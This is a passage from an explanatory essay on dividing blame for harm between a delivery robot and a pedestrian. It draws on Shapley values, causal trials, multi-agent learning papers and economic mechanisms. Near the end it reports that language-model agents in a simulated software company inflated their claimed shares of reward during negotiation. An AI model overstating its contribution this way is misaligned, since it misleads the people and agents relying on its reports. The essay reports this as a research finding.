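The guess depends on how the critic works. Suppose it predicts harm by starting from 3, the harm for Slow/Careless, and adding one amount if the robot is Fast and another if the pedestrian is Careful. The two amounts must sum to 1 to match the recorded 4 for Fast/Careful, but the records don't show how to split that 1 between them.

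- If the critic assigns all of it to speed, it predicts a harm of 3 for Slow/Careful, so the robot's figure is 4 − 3 = 1.
- If it assigns all of it to care, it predicts 4, so the figure is 0.
- If it keeps the adjustments as small as possible, as many fitting methods do, it assigns half to each. It then predicts 3.5, so the figure is 0.5.

The true figure is 3. All three critics predict the recorded combinations perfectly, so testing them on new encounters wouldn't reveal the error. If we make the common-sense assumption that care never makes an injury worse, Slow/Careful must be between 0 and 3, so the robot's figure is between 1 and 4.

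Real people are less consistent, and some take care beside slow robots too. Encounters with these people supply the missing data only if they resemble everyone else. If most of them are frail and suffer 2 units of harm where others would suffer 1, the critic's estimate is 2 instead of 1, and the harm attributed to the robot falls from 3 to 2.

An operator could also deliberately produce something close to Slow/Careful by having a robot approach Fast and then, on randomly chosen trips, slow down after the pedestrian has stopped to look. This would add no risk for her. Producing Fast/Careless, however, would require the robot to speed up beside people who had relaxed, at an expected harm of 10. The pedestrian's difference reward and the robot's Shapley share of 5 both depend on that number.

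### Varying the robot's speed at random

The with-response comparison needs much less. The operator flips a coin before each trip to decide whether the robot goes Fast or Slow, and pedestrians react as they like. Injuries average 4 on fast trips and 3 on slow ones, so the robot's figure is 4 − 3 = 1. The operator does not have to record whether pedestrians took care, because the coin flip makes those who meet fast robots similar, on average, to those who meet slow ones.

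The trial measures only injuries, so it misses the 3 units she spends on care and can't estimate her whole loss of 4. It also has to be large. If the harms are percentage chances of one kind of injury, the standard formula requires about 5,300 encounters at each speed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 4 and 3 percent. About 370 people would be injured during the trial. A company whose robots already go Fast could still defend it, since slowing half of them would reduce injuries, but a company whose robots go Slow would have to speed some up and injure more people.

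The trial's result also depends on what pedestrians know. At the blind corner, a pedestrian has to decide before she sees the robot, so she can only go by the share of robots that are fast. If half are fast, care reduces her expected injuries by 4, which outweighs its burden of 3, so she is always Careful and the trial's estimate is 4 − 1 = 3. If only one in ten is fast, care reduces them by 2.4, which is less than the burden, so she is always Careless and the estimate is 10 − 3 = 7. The estimate drops from 7 to 3 when the share of fast robots rises above a quarter.

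Neither version yields 1, the effect of slowing the whole fleet after telling people. To measure that effect, the operator would have to assign speeds to whole districts at random, announce them, and wait for people to adjust.

#### When the robot slows for a reason

Robots don't usually choose their speed at random. Suppose they go Slow on crowded streets and Fast on quiet ones, and that a crowd adds 4 units of harm at either speed. The recorded harm is then 4 for fast robots and 3 + 4 = 7 for slow ones. Going Fast appears to prevent 3 units of harm, although it adds 1 on either kind of street.

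An auditor can separate the effect of a robot's speed from the effect of crowding by comparing crowded streets only with other crowded streets, if the robots sometimes break their speed rule for reasons unrelated to danger. If they never do, robots always travel at the same speed on equally crowded streets, and there is nothing to compare. The auditor also needs a record of whatever the robot reacted to. For example, a robot may slow down because its camera detects someone looking at a phone. Slow trips will then include more distracted people, and if the log records the speed but not the reason, slowing will look more dangerous than it is.

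### Training with agents that the designer doesn't control

Researchers have been relaxing the assumption that one designer controls every agent. In *ad hoc teamwork*, a designer trains one agent to cooperate with partners it has never met. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes the dominant approach as training the agent with a diverse population of partners. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the problem's definition allows each agent its own reward, but that the vast majority of work gives all agents the same one. It studies agents that pursue different goals within a broader cooperative task. This is closer to the situation of bystanders on a pavement, but it still assumes that the agents share a task.

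*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to teams in which a designer controls some of the agents, such as a warehouse where robots from two companies have to lift a box together. The agents the designer can neither set nor train are *uncontrolled agents*.

A small game from the paper shows why the number of controlled agents matters. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if the choices add up to exactly 1. If each player chooses 1 a third of the time, the team wins 4/9 of its games, and changing any one player's strategy doesn't affect that rate. But a designer who controls two players can make one always choose 0 and the other always choose 1, and the team then wins 2/3 of the time. Similarly, an auditor who examined a fleet of delivery robots one at a time might find that no single robot affected the outcome, even though the operator's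 policy for the whole fleet did.

The training method POAM gives each controlled agent a network that predicts what the others see and do from the agent's own history, and the agent uses a summary of those predictions to choose its actions. Training the network requires the observations and actions of every agent, including the uncontrolled ones. POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than the methods it was compared with, and it performed better with unfamiliar partners. Those partners were programs that five standard algorithms had trained as teams, so their observations were available, unlike a pedestrian's.

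#### Shapley values with uncontrolled agents

*Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) brought Shapley values into this setting, and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) developed the theory further. The later paper writes a team's value as a sum with one term for every group of agents. A group's term is what it produces beyond the terms of the smaller groups inside it. For a pair, this is the pair's value minus what each member produces alone.

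The terms for groups containing only controlled agents add up to *internal cooperation*. The other terms add up to *external teamwork*, which includes what uncontrolled agents do among themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that ignoring external teamwork biases learning because it treats an open system as closed.

On the pavement, internal cooperation is the harm the robot adds alone, and external teamwork is the rest. Both depend on what the pedestrian is assumed to do when the auditor leaves her out. With Slow as the robot's reference action, the split is different in each of the three versions of the street.

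| What the pedestrian does when left out | Harm above the reference case | Internal cooperation | External teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is Careless | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| She is absent | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| She chooses for herself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The framework also assumes superadditivity, which means that separate groups never do worse by merging. A robot and a pedestrian violate this assumption if they cause no harm apart but a harm of 4 when they meet. Wang, Li and colleagues say that the assumption does not make the framework less general, because any game can be converted into a superadditive one. The conversion replaces a group's value with the best total its members could get by splitting up. In this example that total is 0, so the conversion would replace the harm of 4 with 0 and remove the injury that the auditor wants to divide.

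#### How the algorithm learns its shares

Shapley Machine trains a separate value estimate for each agent and pushes these estimates to satisfy Shapley's axioms, without calculating what each smaller group would achieve. To satisfy symmetry, it has the agents share one network. To satisfy efficiency, it sets each agent's reward to the team reward minus the part that the other agents' estimates account for. For example, if the team reward is 4 and the other agents' estimated value falls from 10 to 7 during the step, with no discount for delay, they account for 3 and the agent gets 1.

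In the 2026 experiments, however, the algorithm rescales this correction and subtracts only one hundredth of it, because early estimates are unreliable and a full correction could make learning unstable. Ignoring the rescaling, the agent in the example would get 3.97 instead of 1. The paper proves that its estimates are Shapley values if they satisfy the axioms, but in practice the algorithm enforces one of those axioms, efficiency, very weakly.

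Additivity is harder to translate into a learning rule. The algorithm looks more steps ahead for larger groups, on the grounds that estimates for large groups and for long look-aheads both vary more. It then averages the predictions with weights from a fixed sequence. With the paper's setting for its smaller tasks, the three groups in a team of two get weights of 0.15, 0.1275 and 0.7225. These weights may help an agent learn, but they contain no information about who contributed to an injury, because on the pavement they would be the same whether the robot went Fast or Slow and whether the pedestrian was Careful or Careless.

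The algorithm also needs a value estimate for each uncontrolled agent. It gets one by feeding that agent's observations into the controlled agents' network, under the identity of a controlled agent that isn't playing. For a pedestrian, this would estimate how well a delivery robot would do in her position, but it would require a record of what she sees.

#### Results on the benchmarks

Both papers test the algorithm on a chase, in which at least two of three pursuers must touch an evader at the same time, and on four StarCraft battles. In 2025, Shapley Machine outperformed POAM in the chase and the two smaller battles, but only matched it in the battles of eight units against nine and ten against eleven. Wang, Li and colleagues say Shapley Machine doesn't work well in large environments.

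The theory calls for one look-ahead per group, which is 7 for three agents and 31 for five. For eight and ten agents, the 2026 paper's formula gives 255 and 1,023, but the paper lists 127 and 511. All of these exceed the length of a game, so the algorithm used the game's length instead. The paper also reports unstable training in the large battles. The suggested cause is that every agent's reward depends on predictions for all the others, so the errors add up.

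The 2026 experiments also tested Banzhaf Machine, a version that drops the efficiency axiom, so its shares need not add up to the total. When partners came from familiar algorithms but had learned different behavior, the full Shapley version of POAM did best on every task except the largest battle. When partners came from unfamiliar algorithms, Banzhaf Machine did as well or better in most cases. Dividing responsibility for an injury requires shares that add up to the total, but this requirement can make agents worse at dealing with unfamiliar partners.

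The learned policies also became predictable sooner than those of the original algorithms. Wang, Li and colleagues see this as an advantage for systems that keep learning after deployment, since random exploration can damage real equipment. But if a robot always chooses the same speed in the same situation, an auditor cannot compare it with other speeds in that situation.

Every task in both papers still has a team reward, and a fixed procedure draws each team from known pools of agents. The uncontrolled agents don't learn during training, so they can't respond to better robots by taking less care. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that their systems may behave unpredictably around human users if the assumptions about cooperation fail, and that a principled division of value may be neither fair nor socially desirable.

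### Simulated people

A designer who can't experiment on pedestrians could build simulated ones, which can explore without anyone getting hurt. A model of a person can also serve as a reference, as when Waymo estimated the speed at which an attentive human driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica.

Researchers who study cooperation already train and test agents with stand-ins for people, often in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver dishes together. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues released recordings of people playing it. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, cites their work for the finding that agents trained only with each other often develop arbitrary habits that fail with new partners.

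The library includes several kinds of stand-in. For Overcooked, it uses *behaviour cloning*, which trains a program to predict what the recorded players did in each situation. For a game about collecting food on a grid, the researchers recorded 1,299 games by 180 participants, then trained an agent to score well while staying close to the way people played. For the card game Hanabi, they refer users to stand-ins that another group trained on about 100,000 human games.

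*JaxAHT* judges the quality of its test partners by the best score any agent can achieve with them, and checks that they behave differently from one another. These tests are sensible for a set of training partners, but an auditor needs to know how closely a stand-in matches a person, and small mismatches matter a great deal.

Suppose a simulated pedestrian matches the real one's choice 90 percent of the time. Beside a Fast robot she is Careless one time in ten, so the average harm is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. Beside a Slow robot she is Careful one time in ten, so the average harm is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The with-response figure is then 4.6 − 2.8 = 1.8, but the correct figure is 1. Even at 95 percent accuracy, it would be 1.4.

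For the fixed-action comparison, the auditor can make the simulated pedestrian stay Careful beside a Slow robot, so the result depends on the simulator's model of collisions and not on how well she imitates a person's choices. Engineers can check that model with crash dummies, so a simulator might supply the missing figure of 1 for Slow/Careful more reliably than it predicts whether people will relax.

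Letting the simulated pedestrian learn her own best response can also overstate her loss, because she may overlook an easy way to avoid the robot. In *JaxAHT*, agents trained from scratch to be the ideal partner for a given teammate often scored below what was achievable. A copy trained on recordings is at least limited to things people really do, but if every recorded robot was Fast, the recordings contain no evidence about Slow ones. The copy might then take care beside both, and the robot's figure would be 3.

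A copy also reflects how people behaved when they were recorded. If the operator announces that its robots will go Slow, real pedestrians can hear this and relax, but the copy will behave as before until someone retrains it on new recordings.

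## When shares of harm become penalties or payments

An operator who must pay for a share of a harm and a pedestrian who receives the payment may both act differently because of it. Both also have a reason to tell the auditor whatever would change the share in their favour.

### Paying the pedestrian the robot's share

Suppose the operator must pay the pedestrian the robot's fixed-action share of every harm, with Slow as the reference action. That share is 3 if she was Careful and 7 if she was Careless. When the robot is Fast, her loss after this payment is 7 − 3 = 4 if she is Careful and 10 − 7 = 3 if she is Careless. She therefore stops taking care, and the harm rises from 4 to 10.

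The payment equals the bystander's harm beside the Fast robot minus the harm she would have suffered beside a Slow one if she had behaved the same way. Whatever she does, the payment leaves her with the loss she would have had beside a Slow robot. Taking care isn't worthwhile beside a Slow robot, so she doesn't take care. The operator has no reason to slow down either, because it earns 10 by going Fast and keeps 3 after paying her 7, while going Slow would earn it only 2.

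| Payment beside a Fast robot | Paid if Careful | Paid if Careless | Her loss if Careful | Her loss if Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Fixed-action share | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley share (her reference action is Careless) | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat payment | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A Shapley share does less damage, because only half of it depends on what the pedestrian did. Under each of the three assumptions about a street without her, the robot's share is 2 higher if she was Careless than if she was Careful. She is still better off being Careful, but a pedestrian whose care costs between 4 and 6 would now be Careless.

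A flat payment of 3 does not change her incentive, because she receives it whatever she does. To set it, the auditor has to know the harms and predict that she will be Careful. Covering her whole loss from the robot's speed would take a payment of 4, which includes a cost of care that only she knows. The operator would also owe the payment of 3 to everyone who meets a fast robot, whether or not they are hurt, so someone nimble enough to lose only 2 would gain 1 by seeking the robots out.

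Insurers usually pay only after an injury, so the payment again depends on care. If the operator refunds a fraction f of every injury, a pedestrian loses 4(1 − f) + 3 with care and 10(1 − f) without it. Care is worthwhile only if f is at most one half. The operator could refund more by paying only careful pedestrians, but then someone would have to record who was careful.

A city could instead fine the operator and keep the money. The pedestrian's losses stay at 7 and 10, so she still chooses Careful, and a fine above 8 would make the operator choose Slow. But a fine doesn't divide the harm between them. With a fine of 3, she still bears the whole harm of 4 and the operator pays 3 more, for a total of 7.

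### Rules that hand out exactly the total

Economists know this conflict between dividing a result and rewarding good conduct from studying teams at work. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by Bengt Holmström, considers a team whose output is divided among its members by a rule. Everyone can see the total output, but not how hard each of the others worked. Efforts are efficient when they maximize the output minus the members' total cost of effort. Holmström proved that if the rule always hands out exactly the output, efficient efforts are never a Nash equilibrium.

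Suppose two workers each produce 1 unit of money per unit of effort, and an effort of a costs a worker a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, since any further effort costs more than it produces. Output is then 2 and the efforts cost ½ each, which leaves 1. If the workers split the output equally, each gains only half a unit from an extra unit of effort and stops at ½. Output falls to 1, the efforts cost ⅛ each, and only ¾ is left. A worker will choose 1 only if each extra unit of output raises that worker's pay by a full unit. Doing this for both workers would take 2 units of pay for each extra unit of output, but that output provides only 1.

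That argument assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. Holmström's appendix covers other pay rules, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills gaps in that proof. The model has at least two members, who can each choose any level of effort from zero up. Output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, and extra effort never becomes more productive as effort grows. Members care only about money and their own effort, and an extra unit of money is worth the same to a rich member as to a poor one.

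A team can avoid this result by dropping the requirement to hand out all its output. It could pay each worker 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Each worker then spends ½ to earn 1, provided the other does the same. Somebody outside the team has to keep the output when it falls short of 2, or the workers would share it.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) reports that contracts that don't pay out all of a team's output lead to efficient effort when members are indifferent to risk, but generally not when they dislike it. The paper also describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. With risk-averse members, this contract can produce efficient effort while still paying out exactly the total. Whether it is impossible to combine efficient effort with full payout therefore depends on how people value money.

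Shapley's efficiency axiom also requires shares to add up exactly, but Holmström's theorem covers only rules that use nothing except the total, and a Shapley calculation needs a value for every group. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Shapley penalties must fail. An auditor who has a record of everyone's actions can charge whoever was careless. The theorem doesn't cover the pavement table either, because the robot has only two speeds and the pedestrian only two levels of care. Leaving the whole harm with her divides it exactly and leads to Fast/Careful, which has the highest plain sum. But if an auditor knows only the total harm and people can take a little more or a little less care, then under Holmström's conditions, with avoided harm in place of output, no exact split of the total will make them all take the right amount.

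### Better conduct and more blame

In a 2021 study of blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues found a related conflict that remains even when the auditor knows every agent's policy and can work out what every group could have achieved. They prove that no method of assigning blame can always satisfy *performance monotonicity* together with Shapley's efficiency, symmetry and null-player axioms (they call the last *invariance*), applied to the team's shortfall from its best possible result. Performance monotonicity means that an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well, as long as the others don't change theirs.

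The proof is a game with two agents, who each choose 0, 1 or 2 and then receive a joint reward.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. The reward is 0 and the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have removed the whole shortfall alone by choosing 2, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets a blame of 1. Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 instead. The shortfall drops to 1.1, but agent 2 can no longer improve anything, because the reward is 0.9 whatever agent 2 chooses. By invariance agent 2 gets no blame, so by efficiency agent 1 gets all 1.1, which is more than the 1 it got for choosing 0, even though its new choice raised the team's reward.

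An agent that cares only about its blame would therefore go back to 0, but one that also shares the team's reward would not, because it gains up to 0.9 in reward for 0.1 more blame. The conflict also doesn't arise in every case. If we treat harm on the pavement as the loss of a team of two, the Shapley blame of the robot and of the pedestrian falls whenever either behaves better.

#### The override agent

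Triantafyllou and colleagues show the problem in their grid simulation, where agent 1 steers past hazards and agent 2 can override it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Entering an ordinary cell subtracts 0.01, a slightly worse cell 0.02, and a hazard 0.5. Agent 1 sometimes treats the hazards as ordinary cells. Each override replaces agent 1's move with the best one and subtracts 0.05. Agent 2 decides when an override is worthwhile using a model of how often agent 1 acts well.

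The researchers varied the accuracy of this model. Agent 2 does best for the team when its model is correct, so a method that rewards good conduct should blame it least at that point. Shapley blame did not, so a penalty based on it would give agent 2 a reason to act on a false belief about its partner. *Marginal contribution*, which blames each agent for what it alone could have improved, did blame agent 2 least when its model was correct. But this method is not efficient. In the game above, when both agents choose 0, it assigns each a blame of 2, and the total is twice the shortfall.

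#### Average participation

The alternative that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, *average participation*, works in three steps:

1. For every group of agents, the auditor calculates how much the group could have improved the result while everyone else kept to their policies.
2. The auditor divides that amount equally among the group's *pivotal* members, meaning the agents who add something to at least one group.
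3. Each agent's blame is the sum of its portions divided by the number of groups, which is 3 for two agents and 2ⁿ − 1 for n.

When both agents choose 0, each group could have gained 2. Each agent gets 2 from the group containing only itself and 1 from the pair, so its blame is (2 + 1)/3 = 1. When agent 1 chooses 1, it is the only pivotal agent. It gets 1.1 from its own group and 1.1 from the pair, so its blame is 2.2/3, or about 0.73. Its blame has fallen, as it should, but a third of the 1.1 shortfall is assigned to neither agent. In the pavement example, a Fast robot beside a Careful pedestrian would be blamed for 2 of the shortfall of 3.

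Average participation also passed the override test. It never assigns more blame than the shortfall. Better conduct never increases an agent's blame while the set of pivotal agents stays the same, but it can when the set changes. For example, if every 0.9 in the game were 0.1, agent 1 would raise the team's reward from 0 to 0.1 by switching from 0 to 1, but its blame would rise from 1 to 3.8/3, or about 1.27.

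A further test used four agents who earned a reward only if enough of them chose the right action together. Shapley blame always added up to the shortfall. When at least two agents had to change together, marginal contribution assigned no blame, because no agent could have helped alone. Average participation assigned some blame, but less as the number of agents needed grew. A penalty based on average participation would therefore be weakest for failures that involve many parties.

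All these methods judge an agent by results. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two drivers who collide at a crossing while driving below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other broke no rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based on results blames the law-abiding driver more, and a fine based on that blame would encourage drivers to speed. Triantafyllou and colleagues see rules of conduct as a complement to their approach, and a court would probably first consider that one driver ran a stop sign.

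### Claims about losses

Any payment that covers the pedestrian's cost of care has to rely on the cost she reports. Her true cost is 3, so the operator owes her 4 for the robot's speed. If she claims a cost of 6, she gets 7, and her conduct is consistent with either figure.

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised payments that make it best for everyone to tell the truth. Suppose a city has to choose one speed for the robots and asks the operator and the pedestrian how much Fast is worth to them compared with Slow. The operator truthfully reports a gain of 8, and the pedestrian a loss of 4. The city chooses Fast because 8 is more than 4. Each party then pays for the loss its report caused the other. Without the operator's report the city would have chosen Slow, so the operator pays 4. Without the pedestrian's report the city would still have chosen Fast, so she pays nothing.

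If she claims a loss of 7, the city still chooses Fast and nothing changes for her. If she claims 9, the city chooses Slow, but she has to pay 8, the amount the operator loses, to avoid a loss of 4. She can't gain by lying, and the city never has to estimate her cost of care.

With these payments, each party ends up with its marginal contribution to the total. The operator keeps 8 − 4 = 4, which is the total with it (4) minus the total without it (0). The pedestrian ends up at −4, because the total is 4 with her and would be 8 without her. Like difference rewards, these contributions don't add up to the total of 4. They sum to 0, and the remaining 4 is the operator's payment, which the city has to keep. If the city passed the money on to the pedestrian, she would receive whatever she claimed and would claim just under 8.

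In a version that compensates her, the city pays her the operator's reported gain of 8 when it chooses Fast and charges the operator her reported loss of 4. Neither party can change its own payment except by changing the speed, so both still do best by reporting truthfully. But the city must add 4 of its own. Economists have proved that, in general, no payments can make truthful reporting best for everyone, lead to the choice with the highest total value, and always sum to zero.

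The method also fails when people coordinate their claims. Suppose two pedestrians would each lose 2 from Fast, but both claim 9. The city chooses Slow, and neither pays anything because either claim alone would have led to the same decision. The pedestrians avoid a joint loss of 4, while the operator loses 8.

Chen and colleagues' side payments, which are based on threat power, do sum to zero. In their escape-room game, two of three players must hold a lever, losing 1 each, while the third goes through the door and earns 10. The payments leave each player with a third of the total of 8, or about 2.67, so the one who escapes pays about 3.67 to each of the others. The algorithm already knows every player's rewards, so nobody has to report them, whereas an operator would have to ask a pedestrian for theirs.

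### Software agents that negotiate their shares

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents settle such payments among themselves. Each agent pursues its own reward. Before acting, it estimates what everyone could earn by cooperating and judges whether its planned action would help or hurt the others. It asks for a payment if the action would help them and offers compensation if it would hurt them. After the task, each agent estimates its Shapley value from the record of the run and negotiates over how to redistribute the rewards. The messages follow fixed formats for stating a plan, proposing a transfer with a reason, and agreeing, disagreeing or making a counter-proposal.

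The simplest test is an escape room for two, in which one agent pulls a lever at a cost of 1 and the other earns 10 at the door. Their Shapley values are 4.5 each, so the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5. Agents that could not negotiate consistently failed to escape, and agents with ordinary negotiation succeeded only occasionally. Agents that reasoned about payments only before acting cooperated, but the first to reach an agreement often got an unfairly large share. With the full method, the agents cooperated and their payoffs came close to the Shapley values.

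The next test was a battle in which four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attack earned only 0.5. With ordinary negotiation, the heroes mostly attacked and rarely protected one another. With the full method, they shared the protective work and fought much better. Their agreed shares were within 3 percentage points of those Hua and colleagues had calculated as correct. When the agents reasoned about payments only before acting, their shares were off by as much as 6.3 points.

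In a simulated software company, the agents were less accurate. Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a range based on its lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. In one of two projects, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25 percent, but their ranges were 5 to 11.7 percent and 30.9 to 47.1 percent.

The agents also inflated their claims. In the other project, the chief executive first asked for 20 percent and settled for 5. During the talks, four of the six roles claimed 20, 25, 15 and 40 percent, which left nothing for the other two. The four ended up with 70 percent in total. Negotiation reduced these claims because the agents could all see who had produced what.

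The formula for the agents' estimates also differs from Shapley's. As printed, every term of the sum uses the same number, which is the amount the agent adds when all the others are already present. The weights add up to 1, so the result is that number, a difference reward. If neither agent in the escape room earns anything alone, the formula gives each agent a value of 9, for a total of 18 when there is only 9 to share. The agents then have to close the gap by bargaining.

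A passer-by can't take part in any of this. A robot using the method might work out that going Fast hurts the pedestrian and offer her a price, but she would have to answer while deciding whether to stop. The protocol has messages for agreeing, disagreeing and making a counter-proposal, but none for somebody who says nothing. A residents' association could bargain for pedestrians in advance, but it would have to guess their costs of care, and visitors would be bound by terms they had no part in. The settlement after the task is also calculated by adding up the rewards in the robot's log, which contains the operator's gain of 10 but not the pedestrian's loss of 7, so the total leaves out the harm from going Fast.
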